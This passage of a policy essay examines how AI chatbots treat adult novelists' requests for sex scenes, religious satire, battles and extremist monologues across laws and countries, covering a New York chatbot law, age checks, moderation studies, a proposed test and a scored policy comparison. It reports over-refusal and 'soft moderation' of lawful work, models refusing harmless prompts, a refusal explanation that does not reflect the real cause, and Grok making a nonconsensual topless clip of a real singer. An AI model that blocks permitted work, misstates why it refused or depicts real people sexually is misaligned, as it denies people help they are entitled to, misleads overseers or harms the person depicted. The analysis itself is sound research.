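xAI released the kind of setting that OpenAI held back. Its image and video tool, Grok Imagine, launched in August 2025 with a "spicy" option. A reporter for The Verge chose that option for a video of the singer Taylor Swift and got a topless clip without having asked for nudity. The only age check was a question about year of birth.

xAI's permissive rules suit the novelist, but the "spicy" option treated a real singer like an invented character. Grok's later edits of women's photographs, which led three countries to block it, had the same fault.

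Anthropic has no switch for adult content and gives most of the choice to developers. Under its constitution, Anthropic sets the outer limits, developers adjust Claude's behavior within them, and users adjust it further if the developer allows. In one of the constitution's examples, a developer asks for depictions of violence in a fiction-writing product. Claude should normally comply, but it may hold back if, for instance, the user appears to be a child. Claude should also examine requests to loosen a default more carefully than requests to tighten one.

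A developer could therefore get the full battle scene from Claude, but not the explicit love scene, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids sexually explicit content for all customers. The constitution gives the novelist a protection that house rules often lack. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with in a product, even if it can't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere.

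### New York's chatbot law

From 1 January 2027, a New York law will give companies less freedom to decide what an unverified user in the state sees. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, lists twelve "unsafe" features that a company may not offer to anyone under 18 or to anyone whose age it has not checked.

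Most of the list concerns companionship. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, or flatter. It may not use personal matters that the user disclosed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. It also may not promote suicide or drug abuse, or encourage the user to keep conversations secret. The last item forbids outputs that "describe" sexually explicit conduct.

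The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts its responses to the user. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the law is not limited to products sold as companions, though no court or regulator has yet said whether it covers general-purpose chatbots. AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) assumes that it covers ChatGPT. Tools for research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. A fiction tool could hardly meet that condition, since a novel can be on any topic.

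The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. In practice, as Brinsa (2026) writes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, "every user gets the child's version until proven an adult".

For an adult novelist, the law most clearly affects love scenes, because it has no exception for art. Its definition of sexually explicit conduct comes from a federal statute on images of child abuse, in which "graphic" refers to what a viewer can see. It is unclear how a court would apply that definition to prose.

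None of the twelve items mentions religious satire, battle violence or hate speech. The extremist monologue should be safe if it is written as a page of a novel. But some novelists find a character's voice by interviewing the character, and a chatbot that answered as the fanatic might be suggesting that it is a fictional human.

The law could also affect ordinary editing. Telling a writer that the ending drags might count as giving a personal opinion, and praising a chapter might count as flattery. If a novelist is writing fiction about her own illness, the chatbot could not draw on what she said about it last week. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

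The law lets a company offer all of these features to adults who pass an age check, but it doesn't require the company to provide the check. A company that earns little from fiction writers might skip the check and give everybody in New York the restricted version.

A company might also apply that version outside New York, although the law does not cover users who are physically elsewhere. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts twelve states with some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, and a company may find it easier to apply one rule nationwide than twelve different ones.

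Supporters and critics disagree mainly about the law's breadth. Common Sense Media called it the strongest such law in the country. The industry group Tech:NYC said the law could cut children off from tutoring and homework help. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier draft, made a similar complaint and called the definitions overbroad.

Courts may have to decide whether New York's chatbot law violates the First Amendment. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports a First Amendment suit in November against a separate New York law on social media. If somebody sued over the chatbot law, the state could cite the *Paxton* ruling on age checks, but that ruling would be little help in defending the law's limits on opinions and praise.

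### The privacy cost of an age check

In New York, a company may not rely on a user's claim to be an adult, but it may accept a user's claim to be a child. Until the attorney general writes detailed rules, a company must offer more than one way to check age. At least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete the information used for the check immediately, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

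These are good safeguards, but they depend on everyone who handles the data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and may have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. Predicting age from behavior avoids the need for documents, but it may require software to analyze what people write, including novelists' unpublished drafts.

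Age prediction also makes many mistakes. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million of them could have used an adult mode.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are under 18, and its software mistakes 12% of the minors for adults and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Twelve minors get the adult version, while 45 adults must prove their age with a document or face scan or accept the teenage version. Making the software strict enough to stop those twelve would also flag more adults.

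Whether an age check is worthwhile depends on what it protects children from. The case is strong for a chatbot that flirts with its user, but weaker for a love scene in a manuscript, since a 16-year-old can borrow novels with similar scenes from a library. The risk to adults also matters, and it varies by country. A leaked record of erotic requests might embarrass a writer in Chicago, but it could help convict a writer of gay romance in China.

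A provider can make age checks less burdensome by asking for proof of age only when a user first requests explicit material, and by using an outside service that reports only whether the user is over 18. New York's law discourages waiting for such a request because it also requires a check for opinions and flattery, which gives the provider of a general-purpose chatbot reason to check everyone at the start.

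### Models that follow a supplied policy

An adult-content switch that is only on or off is too coarse for a novelist, who may want explicit injuries and a convincing fanatic but no explicit sex. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) tested a finer method, in which an authorized person writes the safety rules in ordinary language and the model follows them at the time of use. With the same trained model, a publisher of war fiction could allow detailed wounds but forbid working instructions for a bomb, and a publisher of children's books could forbid both.

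The researchers first tried the simplest approach, giving an ordinary model the written rules along with examples of good answers. This did not work well enough, because the rules were complex and good examples were hard to produce in large numbers. They then trained a model on many different sets of rules, so that it learned to read whichever set it received and be as helpful as those rules allowed. Changing the rules afterwards required no further training.

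Later work on giving models safety rules at the time of use has often aimed to make them stricter. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), which concerns models that process both images and text, notes that adding safety guidelines to a request often makes these models refuse harmless requests. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a separate program assesses each request, blocks clearly dangerous ones, and passes on the rest with a note about possible risks. The program writes the note, so the user has no say in it.

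OpenAI gave developers more control in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that classify text according to a policy the developer supplies. A fiction company could use them to enforce its own content rules but would need another model to write the stories.

These methods make it easier to serve people who want different rules, but they don't determine who should write the rules. If any user could supply a policy, a propagandist could write one that permits propaganda. A provider would still need fixed rules limiting what a policy may allow.

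### The case for choice and its limits

Adults generally decide for themselves what to read and write, and novelists know more about their own books than the provider does. Letting people choose also handles moral disagreement better than any single default. In the earlier example of two countries, a setting would give each person the rule they wanted, including the outvoted minority in each country.

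But the provider must still choose a good default, because most people never change their settings. The usability consultant Jared Spool collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5% had changed anything. The study was informal and is now old, and a novelist whose request is refused has more reason to look for a setting than somebody typing a letter. Even so, a provider that hides the setting in a menu makes the choice for most of its users. It could instead mention the setting the first time a request needs it.

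A user's consent does not make unlawful content lawful. A provider that offered a switch labeled "explicit" in China would create evidence against itself, much like the written instructions that helped convict Alien Chat's operators. A saved preference for religious satire could be used as evidence against the novelist in Lahore.

Users also cannot consent for other people. Taylor Swift did not agree to the "spicy" video, and no setting chosen by a stranger could change that. The two lovers in the novelist's chapter are invented, so nobody's consent is needed unless one of them is recognizably the novelist's former partner.

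The monologue is a harder case, because the minority it attacks would suffer if somebody reused the speech as propaganda. A setting that anyone can turn on is a poor safeguard against that. The developer of a fiction product is better placed to permit such a speech, because it can see the manuscript, knows how customers use the tool and can close an account. However, OpenAI's fixed rule on hateful content, read literally, would not let the developer permit it.

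## Testing what models do in different countries

Published policies cannot show whether a novelist in Lahore gets the same answer as one in Chicago. Researchers have started to test how models treat sensitive subjects across countries and languages, but they have mostly used questions and provocative statements rather than requests for fiction.

### Fifteen models and twelve locations

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues report the largest test so far in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for a security conference in February 2026. They compiled 1,118 queries on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and various dangerous subjects such as bomb-making. Most are blunt statements or questions, such as where to find prostitutes in Cuba. They translated the queries into 13 languages, sent a selection to 15 models and collected more than 700,000 replies. They queried eight of the models online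 through VPN connections in 12 countries, and ran the downloadable models on their own servers, where location could make no difference.

The researchers counted open refusals ("hard moderation") separately from evasive, partial or lecturing answers ("soft moderation"). Together the two affected about 70% of replies on the miscellaneous subjects, 53% on hate speech, 42% on sexuality, 17% on politics and 13% on religion. Sexual queries drew the most open refusals, at 22%. The low figure for religion fits the companies' published policies, which contain no rule against blasphemy, though a statement about religion is a much milder test than a satire of a prophet.

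The figure for hate speech is weak evidence of how models would handle the extremist monologue. In one example, the researchers counted it as soft moderation when Google's Gemini responded to the query "Gay people are a burden to our society" by saying it strongly disagreed. Disagreeing with a bigoted statement is not obviously evasive, and a model has no reason to argue when it is writing a bigot's speech for a novel.

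The measured rate of soft moderation also depended on which model classified the replies. Two general-purpose models flagged about 16% of replies, while a classifier the researchers had trained for the task flagged 54%. Two people checked more than 12,000 of the classifications and agreed with the new classifier 91% of the time, but they presumably used the same broad definition. Comparisons between groups are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

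### How far the study separates location, language and chance

The study's best-known comparison is between queries in German, where 14.3% of replies showed soft moderation, and queries in Zulu, where 24.9% did. These figures are averaged over all locations, so they do not describe users in Germany or South Africa. German queries also had the highest rate of open refusals.

| Language of the query | Open refusals | Soft moderation | Total |
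|---|---|---|---|
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
| Portuguese | 6.6% | 15.8% | 22.4% |

The total gap between German and Zulu is therefore about 6 points rather than nearly 11. Part of the difference is in how the models declined, since they refused outright more often when someone wrote in German.

Lipphardt and colleagues speculate that models have seen little Zulu in training and respond cautiously when uncertain. Translation could also contribute. The researchers used Google Translate for Zulu and DeepL for German. Native speakers checked the results and made minor corrections, but an awkward Zulu sentence could still lead a model to ask for clarification or misunderstand the request, and both count as soft moderation.

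Other studies do not show that models are generally more cautious in less common languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 test prompts in English but only 7 in Somali. *HealMed* (2026) found the opposite pattern on medical questions for the older GPT-4o, which refused 2% of questions in Zulu, against 0.44% across nine languages. The newer GPT-5.4 refused almost none. The direction of the difference seems to depend on the model and the task, so the Zulu result is a poor basis for predicting how a model will treat a novelist writing in Zulu.

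The evidence on location is weaker because a country's average moderation rate partly reflects which companies serve that country. Queries sent from Russia had the highest rate, 33.0%, against a global average of 29.8%. But only three of the eight online models were available there, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the highest overall rate of any model in the study. In Cuba and Iran, only DeepSeek answered.

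A fairer comparison uses one model and one set of subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its replies about German politics when the queries came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. No Indian law explains why a model should take more care over German politics there. But these gaps are among the most extreme the researchers found across a great many combinations, and some gaps will be large by chance. Each figure rests on about 20 statements in 13 languages, and the researchers chose half of those statements at random.

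Lipphardt and colleagues also sent each query only once. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same person can send the same request twice and be refused the first time but get a chapter the second. They acknowledge that they would ideally have sent each query several times, but the test had already cost about €5,100. Without repeats, nobody can tell how much of the gap between India and Brazil is due to chance.

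Moderation varied far more between models than between countries. On statements about sexuality in Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of its replies and GPT-4.1 moderated 6.9%. Newer models have replaced both, but a novelist who gets a refusal would probably still gain more from trying another model than from using a VPN to appear to be in another country.

### Warnings about challenged books

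In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) tested six models on 200 books that somebody had formally asked an American school or library to restrict, and on 200 comparable books with no record of such a request. They asked each model 17 questions about each book, which produced 40,800 replies. The models refused only 30 times, or 0.07%.

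Warning language appeared in 45% of the models' replies about challenged books and 33% of their replies about the others. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude to 15 for Gemini, with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in between.

Some of those extra warnings were probably accurate. Yu and colleagues estimate that about 65% of the challenged books contain sexual content, compared with 5% of the others. They also found warnings by searching for phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit", which doesn't distinguish warnings from descriptions. The widest gap, 19 points, came from a request for a library catalog note on why a book had been challenged, which a model can hardly write without naming the objection. The 8 to 15 points therefore measure a difference in treatment, but not how much of it was excessive.

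The study covers American challenges to books and leaves open whether the same pattern holds for books restricted in China, India or Germany. It also covers only questions about existing books. A model that discusses *Lolita* with a parent or teacher might still refuse to write a page like it. The study does show that a test that counted only refusals would have found almost no difference between the two sets of books.

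### Satire of leaders in different countries

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) comes closer to fiction because it included requests for satirical limericks. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for these limericks and for protest flyers against leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish such criticism, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not. The models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second.

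The board sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the user. In one reply, Gemini 3 Pro still declined to criticize the King of Thailand and cited Thai laws against insulting royalty. The board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

Taiwan protects political criticism, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, which suggests that speech law is at most part of the cause. Models may have learned from their training text or from later training that certain subjects are sensitive, without connecting those subjects to any law.

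The board repeated each request five times and used a statistical method that allows for similarities among replies about the same country, target or model. It estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 27. The range is wide mainly because ten places are a small sample, however many replies the board collected for each. The results for particular models also need caution, because the board writes that Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer or limerick, but one of its tables lists a 25% refusal rate for that model for Taiwan.

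The results concern political speech, and the two groups did not differ on every kind of request. Models declined to give opinions about leaders 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirize violence against leaders in both. A novelist in Brisbane might get less help mocking the Thai king than mocking King Charles, but nobody has shown that models also give less help with mocking a prophet.

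### The gap in the evidence

No published study appears to have sent the same fiction requests from different countries. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) asked five models for jokes, but varied the identities of the speaker and the target. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) sent four models 20 increasingly explicit sexual requests, which it acknowledges may be too few to generalize from. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested creative prompts for interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 repeatedly refused four harmless prompts as dangerous "cyber content". Some other refusals did not recur on a second attempt.

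Anyone who says that a model is stricter with novelists in one country than in another is guessing or generalizing from other kinds of requests.

### A test of the four requests

The missing test would use the love scene, the religious satire, the battle and the extremist monologue. Each needs many versions, with different characters, periods and plots, because a model might refuse a request because of a single detail. The tester should add no special instructions, so that the replies show the model's default behavior.

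Location and language have to vary separately. The smallest useful design has two countries and two languages, which makes four groups.

| Location | Request in English | Request in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Group A | Group B |
| India | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A with C, or B with D, shows the effect of location, while comparing A with B, or C with D, shows the effect of language. A casual test would compare an American writing in English with an Indian writing in Hindi, which would not show whether location or language had changed the answer.

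Every group should be tested with the same stories. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found large differences between languages but used a different dataset for each, so it could not isolate the effect of language. Translations should also keep the setting and the target of the satire, since the Oversight Board found that the country in the request can matter by itself. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three bilingual reviewers per language rated a sample of 100 translated questions for accuracy and naturalness. Translated fiction needs at least as much checking, because one coarse word can make a love scene pornographic.

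Testing a model through a VPN may not show what users in that country get. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) found that 72% of the websites it tested in India loaded more outside content over a VPN than over a local connection, and the study used physical machines in each country. It tested websites rather than chatbots, but a chatbot provider may also recognize a VPN or rely on the country of the user's account. The provider could run a better-controlled test by changing the location that its system gives the model.

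That would also be the only responsible way to test the satire request for Pakistan. An outside researcher who rented a computer in Lahore and used it to request a satire of Muhammad could expose the computer's owner to prosecution under Section 295-C.

Testers should use both the public chatbot and the API, the direct connection that providers sell to developers. Results from one may not hold for the other (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026), and a country's restrictions may exist only in the chatbot. Lipphardt and colleagues used only the API for their online models.

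### Scoring the replies against local law

The tester should score each reply as a full chapter, a softened chapter or an open refusal. If the novelist asked for a whole love scene, a version that stops before the sex is softened. So is a battle without wounds, or a fanatic who keeps apologizing for his views. The tester should record warnings separately, because a full chapter with one line of caution above it is a much smaller problem than half a chapter.

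Software can find many open refusals, but its results need checking. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. Fiction that a model has softened is harder to detect, and readers who know the language and the genre should judge it without knowing which country the request came from.

Lawyers in each country should then decide whether the request was lawful there, before they see how the model responded. If the model wrote something, they should also check the text, because a lawful request for a battle scene could produce one that glorifies cruelty.

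| Reply | Lawful where the user is | Unlawful where the user is |
|---|---|---|
| Full chapter | The novelist gets lawful help | Legal risk for the user and perhaps the provider |
| Softened chapter | Soft moderation of lawful work | Partial compliance, and perhaps still a risk |
| Open refusal | Wrongful refusal | Compliance with local law |

Under this scheme, refusing the satire counts as a wrongful refusal in Chicago and as compliance in Lahore, regardless of the law's merits. Some cases will fit neither category, and the tester should report these separately. For example, an Indian court would consider whether the satirist acted with malice, which a test prompt cannot establish. The tester should also record whether the model told the user that local law had affected the answer.

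### How many replies the test needs

Suppose the tester wants to be able to detect a gap as large as the one between 14.3% and 24.9%. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists, and ask for an 80% chance of finding a real one, which they call 80% power. For two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent replies needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

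The number 7.85 comes from the two chosen standards. The part in square brackets is 0.143 × 0.857 plus 0.249 × 0.751, or about 0.310. The square of the gap, 0.106, is about 0.0112. The result is about 217, which rounds to 220.

Smaller gaps take many more replies to detect. By the same formula, telling Russia's 33.0% from the average of 29.8% takes about 3,300 replies per group. A small test could therefore detect a language effect as large as the one for Zulu but miss a location effect as small as the one for Russia.

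The replies must also be independent, which replies to the same prompt are not. If a tester writes 22 love-scene prompts and sends each one ten times, the 220 replies reflect only 22 ideas. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each prompt is sent and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike the replies to one prompt are. If ρ were 0.3, sending each prompt ten times would raise the requirement from 220 replies to 814. Sending each prompt twice would raise it only to 286, from 143 different prompts, and would still show how often the answer changes by chance.

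Sending the same prompts to every group recovers some of this loss, because the tester can compare the groups prompt by prompt. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* did this with 200 texts per group, counting only the texts whose outcome changed, and corrected for making many comparisons. The fiction test needs the same correction because checking location and language for each of the four requests makes eight comparisons. At the 5% standard, there is about a one in three chance that at least one would show a gap by luck.

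With 220 replies for each request in each of the four groups, the test needs 3,520 replies per model, which is practical even through a public chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* used a limit of 150 queries every three hours, and at that rate the fiction test would take about three days. The paper cautions that a provider's terms may restrict automated use, even for research. A test of 12 countries in 13 languages would need about 137,000 replies per model, so it makes sense to start with a few countries whose laws differ sharply.

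All the groups should run on the same days. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports tests repeated every two weeks, in which GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025 without any announcement. A tester who covered the United States in July and India in August could mistake such a change for a difference between the countries.

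## A worked comparison of four policies

A provider that ran such a test would know how often its model refuses lawful requests and how often it answers unlawful ones. It would still have to decide which error is worse, and by how much. An invented case shows how far the choice of policy depends on that decision.

### The invented case

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests from adult novelists: 300 for explicit scenes, 100 for religious satires, 400 for battles and 200 for extremist monologues. Country A has 40% of the users, B has 30%, C has 20% and D has 10%, and users in each country ask for the same mix. Country A allows all four kinds of request. B forbids the monologues, C forbids the satires, and D forbids the satires and the explicit scenes. The countries and numbers are made up, and real laws are seldom so clear.

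| Request | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit scene | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 (unlawful) | 300 |
| Religious satire | 40 | 30 | 20 (unlawful) | 10 (unlawful) | 100 |
| Battle | 160 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 400 |
| Extremist monologue | 80 | 60 (unlawful) | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| All requests | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

In total, 120 requests are unlawful where the user makes them: 60 monologues, 30 satires and 30 explicit scenes. For each policy, R is the number of wrongful refusals, and U is the number of unlawful requests that the model answers.

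### The errors each policy makes

*The strictest law everywhere.* The model refuses whatever any of the four countries forbids, so it writes only the battle chapters. Of the 600 requests it refuses, 120 are unlawful, so R is 480 and U is 0. Half of the wrongful refusals affect users in A, where all four kinds of chapter are legal.

*The most permissive law everywhere.* The model follows A's law for everyone and writes all 1,000 chapters. R is 0 and U is 120.

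*Localization.* The model applies the law where the user is, but makes mistakes. Assume that it misses 10% of the unlawful requests, so U is 12, and refuses 5% of the 480 lawful requests in B, C and D, so R is 24. Users in A see no errors because there is nothing to filter. The 5% applies to every subject, so half of the wrongful refusals involve battles. A real filter would probably make more mistakes on chapters that resemble the forbidden ones.

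*A permissive default with an opt-in.* The model writes everything except explicit scenes, which users must first turn on in their settings. If 60% of the people who request explicit scenes do so, the model refuses the other 120 requests. Of these, 12 come from D, where the scenes are unlawful, so R is 108. The unlawful works it still writes are the other 18 explicit scenes in D, the 60 monologues in B and the 30 satires in C and D, so U is also 108.

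### Scoring the errors

To compare the policies, a provider can give each one a score of R + kU, where k is how many times worse an unlawful answer is than a wrongful refusal. The lowest score is best.

| Policy | R | U | Score if k = 0.1 | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 10 | Score if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest law | 480 | 0 | 480 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Permissive | 0 | 120 | 12 | 120 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
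| Localization | 24 | 12 | 25.2 | 36 | 144 | 624 |
| Permissive with opt-in | 108 | 108 | 118.8 | 216 | 1,188 | 5,508 |

The strictest law scores 480 whatever k is, and the permissive policy scores 120k, so the strictest law is better only if k exceeds 4. Someone who thinks an unlawful chapter is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal (k = 2) should prefer the permissive policy of writing everything.

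Localization scores 24 + 12k, which is lower than 120k when k is above about 0.22 and lower than 480 when k is below 38. It therefore beats both universal defaults for a wide range of opinions about which error matters more. A provider that could localize this accurately but chose the strictest law would be acting as if one unlawful chapter were worse than 38 wrongful refusals.

The opt-in policy is never the best, because localization makes fewer errors of both kinds. It would not be the best even if localization were unavailable, since it beats the strictest law only when k is below about 3.4 and the permissive policy only when k is above 9. The setting blocks nine lawful scenes for every unlawful one because it depends on what users want rather than where they are. It may still be a good way to handle taste, but the score doesn't measure that. The score also doesn't distinguish a novelist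 who saw the setting and left it off from one who never found it.

### Whether a real filter could do this well

Localization wins partly because its assumed error rates are low. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026), which tested AI models on Germany's law against inciting hatred. In its method, a lawyer breaks the offence into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a post calls for violence, whether it targets a protected group and whether it could disturb the public peace. The model answers each question separately, and fixed logic combines the answers.

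This method caught 82% to 89% of the unlawful posts, so it missed slightly more than the 10% assumed here. Of the posts it flagged, 80% to 86% were unlawful. In the invented case, localization refuses 132 requests, of which 108, or 82%, are unlawful. The assumptions are therefore close to what the method achieved. However, von Cossel is affiliated with the group behind the method and tested it on social media posts rather than fiction.

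When the models judged posts without this structure, only 34% to 49% of the posts they flagged were unlawful. Von Cossel warns that models can confuse what is morally offensive with what is illegal, which would be a serious fault in judging a fanatic's monologue. If a filter of this kind still caught 108 unlawful requests in the invented case, it would also refuse between 112 and 210 lawful ones. Localization would then do better than both universal defaults for k between about 1 and 31 if it refused 112 lawful requests, and between about 1.9 and 22.5 if it refused 210. This estimate is rough because the share of flagged texts that are unlawful depends on how common unlawful texts are.

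Other German offences are hard for models too. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), on criminal insult and defamation, notes that current systems only partly meet national legal thresholds.

A provider can also make a filter stricter or looser. Suppose a stricter version missed 5% of unlawful requests but refused 15% of lawful ones in B, C and D. R would rise to 72 and U would fall to 6, which improves the score only if k is above 8. *RISA* (2026) found a similar trade-off in tests of harmful and harmless prompts, where a setting that reduced needless refusals could also weaken protection against harmful requests. The best setting varied by model.

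Choosing a better model may avoid some of the trade-off. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. On one set of harmless prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. A provider may therefore not need to refuse many lawful chapters in order to catch the unlawful ones. But the study tested responses to harmful requests, not illegal ones, and a model that reliably recognizes bomb-making instructions may be poor at recognizing what is illegal in country C.

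### If the satire ban is invalid

So far, the score has treated every national law as equally binding. The UN Human Rights Committee considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the Covenant except where they target incitement, though Cox disputes this. If the provider accepts the Committee's view and stops counting the satire bans in C and D as valid law, refusing to write a satire there counts as wrongful, and writing one no longer counts as an unlawful answer.

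| Policy | R before | U before | R after | U after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest law | 480 | 0 | 510 | 0 |
| Permissive | 0 | 120 | 0 | 90 |
| Localization | 24 | 12 | 51 | 9 |
| Permissive with opt-in | 108 | 108 | 108 | 78 |

The model's answers are the same as before, and only the way of counting the 30 satires has changed. Under the strictest law, the model refused all 30, so R rises by 30. Under localization, it enforced the ban efficiently, refusing 27 and letting three through. R therefore rises by 27, which more than doubles the policy's wrongful refusals, and U falls by three.

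Following the strictest law now beats the permissive policy only if k exceeds about 5.7, rather than 4. Localization beats both for k between about 0.63 and 51. For k between 0.63 and 38, it does so whether or not the ban is valid. A provider can therefore choose among these policies without settling the dispute between Cox and the Committee, though it must take a position on that dispute when it builds the filter.

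If the provider also removed the satire ban from its filter, there would be 510 lawful requests in B, C and D. The filter would wrongly refuse 5% of them, or 25.5 on average, and U would stay at 9. The score would improve by 25.5 whatever k is. But the model would write about 28 of the 30 satires in C and D instead of three, and the police there would still enforce the ban. About 25 more novelists would have a chapter that could get them arrested, and the score doesn't count that risk.

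### Severity of punishment

With a single k, every unlawful answer counts as equally serious, but the penalties vary widely. In the Beijing case over videos of a dead livestreamer, the court ordered the user to apologize and pay compensation, China Daily reports. The man in Hubei who sold AI-written erotica received ten months in prison and a 5,000-yuan fine, according to Kocpc. Inciting hatred in Germany carries three months to five years in prison, and blasphemy in Pakistan can carry the death penalty.

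The number of unlawful texts also predicts prison sentences poorly. In the Yuyao case, examiners classed more than 9,000 of 12,500 sampled still images as obscene, according to the Legal Daily, and the longest sentence was three years and ten months. The novelist Tianyi got ten and a half years over one book, and Sixth Tone reports that four other people went to prison for proofreading, typesetting and printing it. Under U, the book would count as one unlawful answer and the images as thousands.

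A provider could give each kind of request its own weight. Suppose the satire bans count as valid law, an unlawful satire has weight s, and other unlawful answers have weight 2. Localization answers three unlawful satires and nine other unlawful requests, so it scores 24 + 18 + 3s. The strictest law scores 480, so it becomes better once s exceeds 146. A real chance of a death sentence might justify a weight that high. But the provider could avoid the same danger by using a much broader filter for satire in C and D, without refusing satires in A and B.

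### Risk to the user

The score doesn't distinguish between danger to the provider and danger to the novelist. An unlawful chapter might lead to a fine that a large provider can easily pay and a prison sentence of several years for the novelist. The provider's lawyers may therefore recommend a low k in a country where the novelist would want a high one.

The score assigns no penalty to any refusal of an unlawful request, even if the provider's record of the request later becomes evidence. It also gives no credit for a notice about the law, which might protect the novelist more than the refusal does.

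### Minors

The invented novelists are all adults. If some were under 18, a model under the permissive policy would write explicit scenes for them, and the score would not count this as an error wherever such scenes were lawful. An opt-in with a reliable age check would do better on a score that accounted for minors.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT's age prediction put some adults in the teenage version, and that frustrated users saw the steps for correcting the error as a threat to their privacy. If this error kept an adult novelist from turning on explicit scenes, the refusal would belong in R, but an adult who gave up before making a request would not appear in the score.

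### The cost of building and of leaving

The permissive policy needs no filters, while localization needs lawyers, testing and regular updates in B, C and D. Von Cossel's logic tree covers one variant of the offence in one of the German statute's eight subsections. A provider would have to do similar work for each law it wanted to apply.

At k = 1, localization scores 84 points better than the permissive policy per 1,000 requests. A provider with millions of requests a day could easily justify the work of localizing, but a start-up with a few thousand a month might not.

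The score also omits what users lose when a provider leaves a country. Fortune (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down AI companion services in China to comply with the rules that took effect in July 2026. A closed service receives no requests, so it cannot refuse lawful ones or answer unlawful ones. If the provider in the invented case left D, its users there would lose help with 60 lawful chapters, but the score would count none of these as wrongful refusals.

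### Who chooses k

The value of k cannot be derived from the arithmetic, and people with different interests would choose different values. A novelist in A might set it close to zero, while a compliance officer worried about a large fine might set it at 50. Members of the minority that a monologue attacks might want a high k for monologues but have no objection to love scenes.

American free speech doctrine strongly favors letting harmful speech through over suppressing protected speech, which corresponds to a very low k. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that platforms should instead weigh the harms on both sides, and do so openly enough for others to examine their judgment.

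A provider chooses a k whenever it sets a filter's threshold, even if nobody writes it down. It could publish its error rates and the weight it gives each kind of error, and let novelists, affected minorities and local lawyers challenge them. Users in D would have particular reason to ask for this, because they make only a tenth of all requests but a third of the unlawful ones, and a single k for the whole service would mostly reflect conditions elsewhere.
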